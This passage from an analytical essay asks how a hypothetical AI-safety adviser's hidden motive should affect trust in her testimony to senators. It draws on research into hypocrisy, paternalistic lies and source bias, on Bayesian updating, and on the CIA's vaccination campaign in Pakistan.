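The third study compared hypocrites with liars. A character's friend mentioned an acquaintance who downloaded music illegally. The character either said that this was morally wrong (the hypocrite), said that she didn't do it herself (the liar), or made no comment. Then she went home and downloaded music illegally. Participants rated her on trustworthiness, likeability and similar qualities. On a 100-point scale, the average was 45 for the character who made no comment, 36 for the liar and 32 for the hypocrite. The gap between the liar and the hypocrite may not be real. When another researcher repeated the study with 338 people, the averages were 47, 36 and 35, and chance could easily explain the difference between the last two. Both times, the liar and the hypocrite scored well below the character who made no comment.

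The fourth study, the most important for the theory, introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. People rated them no worse than somebody who did the same thing and passed no judgement on others. Honest hypocrites are as inconsistent, weak-willed and aware of doing wrong as ordinary ones, so this result suggests that none of those faults is the main objection to hypocrisy. In the fifth study, admitting to a different but equally serious wrong didn't help hypocrites, so a general willingness to confess can't explain the forgiveness, and the confession has to correct the false impression.

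Philosophers have suggested that objecting to hypocrisy is useful because we can seldom check how people behave in private, so we rely on what they say about right and wrong. *The function of hypocrisy norms* links these objections to society's need to keep such statements reliable.

### Is the adviser a hypocrite?

On the usual definition, she is not. She told senators that the Chinese military was dangerous, and her conduct doesn't contradict that. She never said that witnesses should declare all their motives.

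A witness who kept her real fears private might be a hypocrite if she had also campaigned for openness. If she had urged Congress the year before to make AI companies publish their safety test results, arguing that the public has a right to know what it is dealing with, a journalist could write that she demands candour from everyone except herself. The comparison is a little unfair, since publishing a test result can save lives in a way that disclosing a witness's private fears usually can't. But it would make a good headline, and many people who worry about AI do ask companies for transparency.

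The studies of hypocrisy are relevant to the adviser even if she isn't a hypocrite, because they measured how people react when a speaker creates a false impression without saying anything false. The character who called illegal downloading wrong never claimed to avoid it, but participants still thought no better of her than of the liar. If the adviser's testimony led senators to believe that security was her main concern, it may not help her much that she never said so.

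However, the character who made no comment did about nine or ten points better than the liar, so it matters how the adviser phrased her testimony. If she said, "The Chinese military would use these chips to design weapons", she made a claim about China without mentioning her motives, which is more like silence. If she said, "I'm here because I'm worried about the Chinese military", she gave one motive and left out the larger one, which is more like the condemnation and could hurt her more.

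The theory also suggests that people would resent the false part of the adviser's reputation. She came to be seen as a hard-headed defence expert with no unusual beliefs. If she has studied the Chinese military for ten years, she earned her reputation for expertise, and only the part about having no unusual beliefs was false. The hypocrites in these studies gained a reputation for virtue, and none of the five studies tested whether people also mind someone falsely appearing to have no unusual beliefs.

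*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people usually call someone a hypocrite to reject an unwelcome message, and that they are most likely to point out inconsistencies in somebody who threatens them, for example by trying to control what they do. A chip executive who stands to lose sales because of the adviser has good reason to search her essays for contradictions, and so does a senator who voted against the limits and would like to feel better about it. If the charge comes mostly from people who already opposed her, a loud outcry after the journalist's report might accompany very little change of opinion. A survey experiment could distinguish the outcry from a change of opinion.

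### Companies that warn of extinction and build the technology

An AI company whose leaders warn that AI could kill everyone is a far better candidate for hypocrisy than the adviser. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that the people who warn of extinction have done more than anyone to speed up the AI race. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. In early 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who also signed the letter, had invested early in DeepMind and had later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

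These men gave the warnings and built or funded the companies in public, which makes them something like the honest hypocrites of the fourth study. If people objected to hypocrites only for sending false signals, they should object to these men no more than to a company that builds the same systems and never mentions the danger, but Torres clearly objects to them more.

O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) offer a rival theory that explains this better. In *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, they argue that people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys a moral benefit he doesn't deserve, such as a false reputation for virtue, feeling better about himself than he should, or the standing to tell others how to behave. To separate the two theories, they looked at people who behave better in private than in public. Someone who has a bad public image but secretly does good isn't falsely signalling virtue,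 so if people still call him a hypocrite, they must object to more than false signals.

In the first experiment, 310 people read about Noel Biderman, the founder of Ashley Madison, a website for married people who want affairs. Some learned only that he publicly promoted adultery, while others also learned that he was faithful to his wife. In the second experiment, 156 students read about an accountant at a firm that helped either tobacco companies or casinos make more money. He spent ten hours a week helping addicts and donated anonymously to the same cause. The versions differed in whether the addicts he helped were the people his firm was harming.

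| What participants read | Hypocrisy | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Founder promotes adultery | 4.62 | 2.52 |
| Founder promotes adultery but is faithful | 5.23 | 3.10 |
| Accountant helps addicts his firm does not harm | 3.08 | 5.46 |
| Accountant helps addicts his firm does harm | 3.64 | 5.10 |

Both scales run from 1 to 7. People rated the founder as more hypocritical when they knew he was faithful, even though they had learned something good about him. The accountant got less praise for the same good works when they addressed damage his own firm had done. The cigarette maker's rating similarly fell when it advertised its gifts to cancer charities, although the accountant told nobody about his good works. In later experiments, O'Connor and colleagues found that participants suspected such a person of trying to clear his conscience and saw him as hypocritical when he succeeded.

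The wording of the hypocrisy scale may have inflated the first result somewhat. The researchers asked whether the founder was "two-faced", "phony" and "genuine", and a faithful husband who sells adultery is quite literally two-faced. But the results held when they used only the question of whether he was a hypocrite.

The accountant's case resembles that of a company that builds dangerous AI and also pays for safety research. Even if the research is useful and the company is open about the danger, critics may think the research lets the company feel better about itself than it should. Torres makes a related complaint, that people who helped start the AI race now ask governments to treat them as the experts on how to end it. Torres compares them to a man who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. In O'Connor and colleagues' terms, these people are claiming a right to guide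 others that they have forfeited.

Torres also reports their usual defence that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it had better be people who take the danger seriously. If that is right, their warnings may not contradict their work. Whether it is right depends on how fast others would have moved without them, which can't be determined from public opinion about hypocrisy.

O'Connor and colleagues also describe earlier research in which making a statement and then acting against it seemed more hypocritical than acting first and making the statement afterwards, because people took the second order as a sign that the person had changed. An engineer who spends five years building AI systems and then resigns to warn about them should therefore seem less hypocritical than a founder who signs a letter about the danger and opens an AI company four months later.

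The adviser is building nothing, so she has no harm to make up for and no guilt to relieve. Like the founder, though, she may have kept private a better side of herself than the one she showed. The founder's fidelity made him seem more hypocritical but also raised people's overall opinion of him, from 2.52 to 3.10. The adviser could see the same mixed result if the senator admires her fear for humanity. But while almost everyone recognises fidelity as a virtue, many senators would consider a fear of runaway AI eccentric, and then she would seem two-faced without gaining any credit for it.

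### Advocates who change their argument

Some AI safety advocates, unlike the adviser, have changed their arguments in public. One might have spent 2023 telling audiences that it was a moral duty to protect future generations from AI, and now talk only about Chinese missiles. His old speeches are online, so he isn't hiding anything, but anyone who finds them may ask what he really believes.

Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, compared leaders who changed their minds after taking a moral stance (arguing that a position is right) with leaders who did so after taking a pragmatic one (arguing that it would work). The scenarios concerned the death penalty and same-sex marriage, according to the University of Utah. Participants saw a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a pragmatic one, and thought that leaders shouldn't break it. They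 judged leaders who did so to be hypocritical and less worthy of support.

Kreps said that leaders who take a moral stance seem inspiring and persuasive at first, but look worse if they later change their minds. Fradera, who summarised the research for the British Psychological Society, suggests that this could explain why leaders often avoid moral positions. If the same holds for advocates, one who called AI safety a moral duty in 2023 would look worse after changing their mind than one who said then that safety testing was good value for money.

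The study concerned people who reversed their position, but he still wants AI to develop more slowly. He may still believe everything he said in 2023 and have added an argument about China. Listeners who notice only that his argument changed could think he reversed his position, or conclude that he was never serious about the moral argument.

Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, criticises studies of this kind for leaving out details that people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering, such as what prompted the change and whether the person had anything to gain by it. Evidence about presidents supports him to some extent. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* describes a survey experiment on presidents who broke their word about using force, either by backing down from a threat or by entering a conflict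 they had promised to stay out of. Respondents disliked the inconsistency, but minded it less when the president explained that he had new information.

An advocate with a good explanation for changing his argument should therefore give it. If he began to worry about the Chinese military in 2025 because he read a report on its use of AI, he can name the report. The change is harder to explain if he made it because nobody in Washington wanted to hear about future generations. London Business School's *When leaders change their minds* makes the general point that followers don't treat every gap between a leader's words and deeds as hypocrisy, and that some find it understandable.

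### Does a good motive soften the judgement?

Most of the deceivers discussed so far were hiding something unflattering, but the adviser was hiding a fear for other people's lives. Psychologists have studied well-meant deception separately, as prosocial lies, which are told to benefit someone else. In *Are Liars Ethical?*, Levine and Schweitzer (2014) reported three studies in which people judged some prosocial liars to be more moral than people who told the truth. Participants cared about how the lie affected the person who heard it and paid little attention to how it affected the liar.

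In *Prosocial Lies* (2015), Levine and Schweitzer found that telling prosocial lies increased trust in a person's kindness but reduced trust in their word. They measured trust in kindness with a game in which one player hands over money and hopes to get some of it back. They measured trust in a person's word with a game in which one player makes a claim and the other either relies on it or pays to check it.

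The adviser needs people to trust what she says more than she needs them to trust her intentions. When she calls the senator's office about the chip smugglers, the staff have to decide whether to act on what she tells them or spend a week checking it. After the journalist's report, they might well believe that she means the best for everyone and still check everything.

Her silence also differs from a typical prosocial lie, because the senator might not agree that it was for his own good. You will probably thank a friend who says she is busy on Friday to keep your birthday party a surprise, but you may be furious with a doctor who hides a diagnosis because he has decided you would be happier not knowing. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) call deception like the doctor's a paternalistic lie, because it depends on the liar's assumptions about what is best for the other person. In seven studies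 with 2,260 participants, they found that people appreciated lies that clearly benefited them but penalised paternalistic ones. Participants doubted that paternalistic liars meant well, felt the lie had violated their autonomy, and thought the liar had guessed their preferences wrongly.

The senator could make each of these complaints. He may doubt that the adviser cared about his interests if he thinks her real aim was to hold back an industry that employs his constituents. He may say that weighing the risks of AI is his job, and that she took over part of it by deciding which risks he would hear about. And he may tell her that she misjudged him, because he was already worried about runaway AI and would have liked to discuss it.

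Lupoli and colleagues studied lies, and the adviser told none, but the complaint about autonomy doesn't depend on a false statement. She deliberately left the senator with less information for his decision. Her silence would be easier to defend if she had left out her fear because it was irrelevant to the hearing, since she then wouldn't have been deciding for him what he could cope with. Her reason for keeping quiet therefore affects how paternalistic her silence was, just as it affected whether some writers would call it a lie.

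People in these studies resented a paternalistic lie even when it got them the outcome they preferred. Maxey similarly found that people punished presidents for misleading the public even when the operation succeeded. So it would be risky for the adviser to assume that everyone will forgive her once the limits prove their worth. That worth would also be hard to prove, because nobody would see a catastrophe that the limits had helped to prevent.

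Lupoli and colleagues found that liars could repair some, but not all, of the damage by explaining that they had meant well. Somebody who works in politics may find it more natural to say that everybody fits their arguments to their audience. That defence is realistic, but it may be a mistake. In *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) ran six studies with 3,545 participants and found that people penalised speakers who said "It is sometimes okay to lie", and acted accordingly, more than hypocrites who condemned all lying but lied anyway. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they use this result to explain why hypocrisy is so common.

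People forgive a hypocrite who admits that he broke a rule he still upholds, but they punish somebody who admits to lying and says that the rule against it has exceptions. Listeners may worry more about the exceptions because they can't tell when the next one will come. If that is the reason, the adviser would do better to say "I should have told you" than "that's how Washington works", even if she believes the second more firmly than the first.

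## Should an exposed motive lower belief in the argument?

People who dislike how the adviser behaved may still wonder whether she was right. The journalist's report contains nothing new about China. But the senator believed her claim partly because she made it, and he now knows more about why she did. How much he should lower his belief depends on how much he relied on her word.

### Testimony and evidence

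Testimony is a claim that a listener accepts on the speaker's word. Evidence, as used here, is something the listener can check without relying on the speaker.

Suppose the adviser gave the senator a public notice in which a Chinese military institute asks suppliers for a particular chip. The senator's staff can find and translate the notice themselves, so it is equally good evidence no matter who sent it. Suppose she also repeated what a smuggler had told her in confidence about deliveries to a missile laboratory. The staff can rely on that story only as far as they can rely on her honesty and the smuggler's. Finally, suppose she estimated that the limits would delay the laboratory's work by two years. Her estimate draws on ten years of study, and the staff could question her at length without seeing everything that went into it.

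Few people have time to check much for themselves. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, cite Bromme and Goldman's view that most people may have to decide whom to trust before they can decide what is true. A senator's staff can check more than a voter can, but they have many other subjects to cover and may also accept the notice on trust.

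### Biased knowledge and biased reporting

A motive can make testimony unreliable even if the speaker is honest. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two kinds of bias that listeners may expect. A speaker has a knowledge bias if what she knows is distorted, for example because she has seen a lopsided sample of the facts. She has a reporting bias if she is unwilling to report what she knows accurately, for example if she mentions only the facts that suit her.

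*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reports an experiment in which participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked with either industrial or environmental interests. Others learned that his audience was either company workers or environmentalists and tourism businesses.

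When the lawyer had an environmentalist past, participants thought he was sincere but biased, and he persuaded them less than a lawyer with an industrial past who took the same position. Listeners can therefore discount what a speaker says even when they believe he is sincere. When the lawyer was speaking to environmentalists, participants thought he might just be saying what his audience wanted to hear. They rated him as insincere, and he was again unpersuasive.

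The adviser's fear could have produced either bias. If she has spent years reading about what powerful AI could do in the wrong hands, she may sincerely overestimate how much the chips would help missile designers. Or she may know of a study that found older chips work just as well for this purpose, and have decided not to mention it. The journalist's report naturally suggests the second bias, although the adviser withheld information about herself, not about China.

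The senator would need to deal with the two biases differently. If he suspects selective reporting, he can ask her for every study that points the other way. That would not correct a knowledge bias, because even if she told him everything she knew, it would still be lopsided. He would do better to ask somebody who relies on different sources.

Wood explains the results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. If a speaker's background or audience would explain a statement, listeners are less inclined to think she made it because of the facts. They are more inclined to think so if her background and audience would not lead her to say it. So if the adviser had told the senator that one of the three chips on his list had no military use, he would have had good reason to believe her, and some reason to take her more seriously about the other two.

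It is less clear how much a speaker loses by saying what people expect of her. In a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, which Wood also cites, such a speaker seemed slightly less credible than one about whom participants had no expectations, but was just as persuasive. So the gap between Eagly's two lawyers may come partly from the boost the surprising one received. Exposing a speaker's motive is closer to Koeske and Crano's comparison, because the audience goes from knowing of no motive to knowing of one. Its effect may therefore be smaller than the gap between the lawyers suggests.

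### How far belief should fall

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how much a statement is worth. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false).

Suppose the senator gives the adviser's security claim a 40% chance of being true, or odds of 2 to 3, before the adviser speaks. A neutral expert would assert the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. A neutral expert's statement is therefore four times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 8 to 3, or 73%. An expert who wants the limits anyway would assert the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 76% if it were false. That expert's statement is only 1.25 times as likely if the claim is true,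 so the senator's belief should rise to 45%.

Now add checkable evidence that is three times likelier if the claim is true. It triples the odds in both cases.

| What the senator has to go on | Neutral speaker | Speaker who wants the limits anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 40% |
| Her word | 73% | 45% |
| Her word and the evidence | 89% | 71% |

The evidence by itself would have taken him from 40% to 67%. Exposing the adviser's motive removes most of the weight of her testimony but leaves the weight of the evidence. If she had offered only her word, he should end up almost back at 40%. He shouldn't go below that, because learning that she would probably have made the claim whether or not it was true removes a reason to believe it but doesn't give him a reason to think it false.

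A motive matters in this calculation only if it changes the ratio between the chance that a speaker asserts the claim if it is true and the chance that she asserts it if it is false. Suppose a neutral expert is too busy to attend half of the hearings, so she asserts the claim 40% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. Her statement still multiplies the odds by four. If the adviser's fear of extinction only makes her attend more often, and she is as careful as the neutral expert about what she says there, her statement also multiplies the odds by four.

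The figure of 76% is also harsh, because it assumes somebody who would make the claim about three times in four even if it were false. An adviser who is a little too ready to believe bad news about China might make it 85% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, in which case the senator's belief in it should be 59%. He knows from the report that she had another reason to want the limits, but he has to judge for himself how much that reason would distort her account of the facts.

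He may already have allowed for a hidden motive. If he had always thought there was an even chance that she wanted the limits regardless, her word would have raised his belief only to 55%. The report would then lower it to 45% from there, rather than from 73%.

An accusation of a hidden motive deserves less weight than exposure of one, because the accusation is itself testimony. Suppose a chip company's lobbyist would accuse an advocate of a hidden motive 90% of the time if she had one and 80% of the time if she didn't. A senator who had put the chance of such a motive at 20% should raise it only to about 22% after hearing the accusation. The accusation is weak evidence because the lobbyist would probably make it whether or not it was true, and a committed advocate's claims are weak evidence for the same reason.

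Experiments suggest that people adjust for a speaker's bias. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to estimate the value of used cars from the opinions of the buyer's friends, the seller's friends and neutral judges. These sources also differed in how much they knew about cars. A source's bias affected people's estimates more when the source was an expert. Because of the adviser's ten years of study, exposure could likewise hurt her more than it would an amateur, whose opinion the senator had barely counted.

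### Evidence chosen by an advocate

The 71% figure assumes that the adviser didn't pick the evidence to suit her case. Suppose a Chinese regional archive has a 30% chance of containing a notice like hers if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If she looked in one archive and found a notice, that result is still three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

But suppose she searched ten archives and showed the senator one notice without mentioning the other nine searches. He has learned only that at least one of the ten archives contained a notice. The chance of that is 97% if the claim is true and 65% if it is false, so the notice multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.5. He should give the claim a 55% chance of being true, even though the notice is genuine and his staff have checked it.

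If he asks about the other nine archives and learns that they contained no notices, his belief should fall to 21%, well below where it began. Ten archives would have yielded about three notices on average if the claim were true and about one if it were false, and she found one. Her motive gave him a reason to ask about the other archives, but only the result of her search gives him a reason to think the claim is false.

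Selection of this kind is common and needn't be dishonest. An advocate with ten minutes to speak will naturally use her best example. The listener can protect himself by having his staff search the archives, or by asking her how she found the notice and what else she looked at.

### Why honest advisers may hide their views

A speaker with a biasing motive may still tell the truth in order to be believed later. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when the speaker benefits from exploiting that reputation.

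By this reasoning, the adviser's record of accuracy should count in her favour after the journalist's report, but it can't prove that she is telling the truth this time. A lobbyist would hardly ruin a career for one fee, but somebody who believes that a single vote could affect humanity's survival might sacrifice ten years of credibility for one false claim. On the other hand, the chip limits are one of many steps she wants, and she will need senators to believe her about the next one.

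Sobel assumed that a well-meaning adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found that concern for her reputation can lead even a well-meaning adviser to lie. His opening example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken.

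In Morris's model, an adviser with imperfect information about whether a policy is justified makes a recommendation to a decision maker. She either shares his goals or wants more of the policy regardless of the facts. Both later learn whether the policy was justified, he revises his opinion of her, and she advises him again on a new question.

Here is a numerical example of the trap. Suppose the senator thinks there is a 50% chance that an adviser is fair-minded. A fair-minded adviser truthfully reports information that is right 75% of the time. A biased adviser always recommends limits. The last column assumes that, on the next question, the senator starts at 50% and the adviser recommends action.

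| What the adviser said, and what turned out | Chance that she is fair-minded | Senator's belief after her next recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended limits, which were justified | 43% | 57% |
| Recommended limits, which were not justified | 20% | 53% |
| Advised against limits | 100% | 75% |

An adviser who recommends limits loses standing even when she is right, because a biased adviser would have recommended them too. If she advises against them, the senator knows that she isn't biased and will listen to her next year. An unbiased adviser who thinks the limits are necessary therefore has a reason to say the opposite. Morris's result holds even if she cares only about good policy, now and later.

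The trick stops working if honest advisers use it often, because the senator comes to expect them to advise against limits whatever they have seen, and he stops learning anything from their advice. Morris proves that when later decisions matter enough compared with the current one, the advice conveys no information.

Our adviser gave her honest view of the limits and hid a motive, but she had a similar reason for hiding it. If she had said that she feared extinction, the senator would have thought it more likely that she wanted the limits regardless of what China was doing. Even if she had weighed the evidence about China fairly, she could not have proved it. A fair-minded adviser and a biased one would both be tempted to keep quiet, so her silence is only weak evidence that she distorted anything else.

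Such silence can also make the hidden view look stranger than it is. Morris builds on an argument by the economist Glenn Loury, who observed that the people most loyal to a community's values usually care most about staying in good standing with it. They avoid saying things that offend the community, so listeners infer that anyone who does say them is probably disloyal. If respected defence experts keep their fears about AI to themselves, senators will hear those fears mainly from people with no standing to lose, and may conclude that no serious person shares them.

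Morris finds that listeners can gain or lose by paying attention to advisers' motives. Biased advisers sometimes give more accurate advice to look fair, and listeners learn whom to trust, but listeners also lose some of what honest advisers would have told them. Which effect is largest depends on how much the present decision matters compared with later ones.

The trap depends on the senator suspecting bias in only one direction. If he thought an adviser was just as likely to be a secret friend of the chip industry, advising against limits would no longer prove that she was fair. The trap also applies only to information that the adviser can't prove. If she could show afterwards exactly what she had seen, concern for her reputation would encourage her to be honest. She therefore risks little by presenting the procurement notice, but her two-year estimate could make her look biased even if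 it was her best judgement.

People with a bias tend to exaggerate when reputation doesn't restrain them. *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012) describes a laboratory game in which two players knew a target number between −100 and 100 and sent messages to a third, who then had to choose a number and earned most by choosing the target. One sender wanted a choice up to 50 points above the target and the other up to 50 points below it, and only they knew by how much.

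Some senders were labeled "Lobbyist", while others were labeled "Player A" or "Player B". In early rounds, bias affected the lobbyists' messages more than the others'. By the last round, both groups exaggerated persistently, and Minozzi and Woon concluded that competition crowds out people's reluctance to lie. But the computer matched players anonymously and at random in each round, so nobody could get a bad reputation, whereas the adviser has to face the same senators again.

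### What people do when they learn of a scientist's motive

Barnes and colleagues tested how attacks on scientists affect belief in their claims. They gave 439 college students and 199 American adults scientific claims, most of them medical. In one, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder lowered the risk of some cancers. Participants read some claims alone and others with a criticism, then rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale. The figures show how far the average rating fell compared with the claim alone.

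| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist made up data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist made up data in earlier research | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

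Barnes and colleagues found that learning Dr Martinez had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for eight years did about as much damage as learning that his study had no control group. They had expected criticism of the data to do more damage than criticism of the person. Chance could explain the differences among the first four criticisms. Neither attack on a scientist's competence had a detectable effect.

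The participants had good reason to react strongly to the payment, judging by the odds calculation. The researchers had invented the claims or chosen unfamiliar ones, so participants had little to go on besides the scientist's word. But they were probably wrong to treat the payment and the missing control group alike, because a paid consultant can still run a sound study, while a study without a control group provides little evidence about cancer risk.

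Readers also seem to have paid too little attention to competence. If a sloppy researcher asserts a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, his assertion should raise belief from 40% to only 50%, not far above the 45% for the biased speaker. Readers may have dismissed the complaint about sloppiness as gossip, but they also ignored the remark about the university. If senators behave the same way, exposing the adviser's motive could harm her more than a reputation for careless work would.

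None of the versions gave readers evidence they could check, so the experiment can't show whether people would lower their belief only to the 71% that the evidence supports or disregard the evidence along with the testimony. The students who disliked the boastful cigarette maker did at least still believe that it had given the money.

Time may also weaken the discount. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the "sleeper effect", in which a message changes some opinions more after a delay than it did at first. One proposed explanation is that people initially discount a message because they suspect the speaker's motives, but later remember what it said and forget who said it. A senator might then drift back towards the adviser's view, which would be a mistake if he remembered only the smuggler's story and not the procurement notice.

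When a scientist openly campaigns for a policy, people can take that motive into account. In 2014 a team led by John Kotcher showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist and a Facebook post attributed to that scientist. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, the posts covered six levels of advocacy, from reporting a new measurement of carbon dioxide to recommending a specific policy.

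The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by a member of the team, reports that Dr Wilson was as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for lower emissions from coal plants, as when he described the evidence. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos. The team thought people might have been reacting to that policy rather than to a scientist recommending one. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

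Open advocacy can even make a speaker more credible. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults one of two versions of an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one, a professor answered a question with facts. In the other, he also told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers of the second version found him more credible overall, especially in his care for society, but were no more likely to feel called to action. Gardens are an easy subject, and the second version also admitted some scientific uncertainty, so the advocacy may not explain all of the difference.

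How people judge a scientist's motive seems to matter more than whether the scientist has one. *Controversy matters*, a study of 2,453 American adults, varied whether a scientist proposed a solution to problems such as flu or severe weather. The scientist who proposed one was rated more credible in some conditions and less credible in one. The effect depended partly on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Van Sebille and colleagues also describe earlier research in which a persuasive tone reduced trust in scientists because it clashed with what people expected of them, but trust did not fall when the scientists were open about their motives.

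None of these studies involved a scientist caught hiding something. They suggest that the adviser could have campaigned openly for the limits with little loss of credibility, and perhaps admitted her fear as well, if senators saw it as concern for the public. If they viewed her fear the way Dr Wilson's readers viewed nuclear power, candour would have hurt her credibility too. The studies all measured what people thought of the scientist, and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told Eos that whether a credible scientist's statement changes anybody's attitude is a different question.

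### "Her motives are irrelevant"

The adviser's defenders may say that attacking her instead of her argument is an ad hominem fallacy. They would be right that her motives have no bearing on whether the Chinese military would use the chips, and this is a good answer to anyone who says her claim must be false because of what she fears.

It is also a good answer when the argument no longer depends on her. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in medicine. Some of those conflicts are real, but they are a poor reason to reject a vaccine when other researchers with nothing to gain have checked and repeated its trials. Similarly, if the senator's staff have found the procurement notice themselves and searched the other archives, he can make the case for the limits to a colleague without mentioning the adviser, and her fear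 of extinction gives neither of them a reason to doubt that case.

The reply fails when she is asking him to take her word. If she says "trust me, I spoke to the smuggler", her argument depends on her reliability, so she can't object when he examines it. Barnes and colleagues point out that an attack on a speaker isn't always a fallacy, because a conflict of interest or past misconduct can be relevant to the speaker's claims. The reply also fails when she chose which evidence he would see, since he can verify every document she gave him and still have a misleading selection.

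The case for ignoring the adviser's motive is weakest when the senator wants to know what to do. He may accept that the Chinese military would use the chips and still need to know whether the limits are worth the lost sales. He can't learn that from a document, so he has to rely on somebody's judgement of how much each danger matters. If the adviser said the limits were worth it while privately counting the survival of humanity among the benefits, she answered a different question from the one he thought he had asked.

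## Does the damage spread to other advocates and later campaigns?

The adviser's colleague, who has focused almost entirely on missiles for twenty years, also wants to discuss the chip limits with the senator, and someone from another organisation wants to discuss safety tests for AI systems. Neither of them hid anything or had a say in the adviser's decision to hide her motives. If the senator trusts them less because of her, that decision has harmed them too.

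Laboratory experiments can track this kind of spread for only minutes or weeks. The best longer-term evidence comes from Pakistan, where many parents turned away from ordinary health workers after a newspaper exposed the hidden purpose of one vaccination campaign.

### The CIA's vaccination campaign

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured what happened to vaccination after a vaccination campaign's hidden purpose became public. An earlier version, published as a discussion paper in 2021, gives a fuller account of the events. In 2010 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children in the compound to compare with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston, so it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to vaccinate children in the city against hepatitis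 B.

Afridi hired junior health workers who knew nothing about the espionage. The Pakistani health authorities did not know about the campaign. His team started in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011 and moved on to the suburb with bin Laden's compound a few weeks later. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* published the story of the vaccinations on 11 July.

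As far as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann know, the vaccines were safe. But protecting children from hepatitis was not one of the CIA's reasons for paying for them, so the medical purpose was a pretext in the sense defined earlier.

The Pakistani Taliban had opposed vaccination long before this. One of its leaders had said on his radio show that the polio campaign was a plot to make Muslims impotent, and Islamist groups had claimed that vaccines contained pig fat. *The Guardian*'s article supported neither claim, but it showed that a vaccinator could be working for the CIA. The Taliban then issued religious edicts linking vaccination to espionage. One, from June 2012, warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and named Afridi. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think the Taliban's claims that had nothing to do with spying probably became more believable too.

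### Which children missed their vaccines

To separate the effect of these events from everything else going on in Pakistan, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a government household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the entry on the child's vaccination card, because parents often misremember.

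They first compared children by date of birth. Pakistani children who get a first dose of polio vaccine mostly get it within three months of birth, so the parents of a child born in January 2011 had usually decided before the article appeared, while the parents of a child born that September decided afterwards. The main comparison left out children born between March and June 2011, because the article appeared during their first three months. Children receive the measles vaccine later, so the earlier group for measles was children born before July 2010.

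They also compared districts by their 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The coalition won 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts. Parents in its strongholds were more likely to hear the Taliban's message and to believe it.

Economists call the combination of the two comparisons difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose vaccination fell from 50% to 49% in a district with little Islamist support, and from 40% to 29% in a district with a lot. The estimated effect is

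(29 − 40) − (49 − 50) = −10 percentage points.

Comparing each district with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as poverty. Subtracting the change in the first district then removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as a national vaccine shortage.

The published result is that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. These are percentages of the average vaccination rate. Between 28% and 45% of children had a first dose recorded on their card, depending on the vaccine, so the fall was roughly 10 or 11 percentage points.

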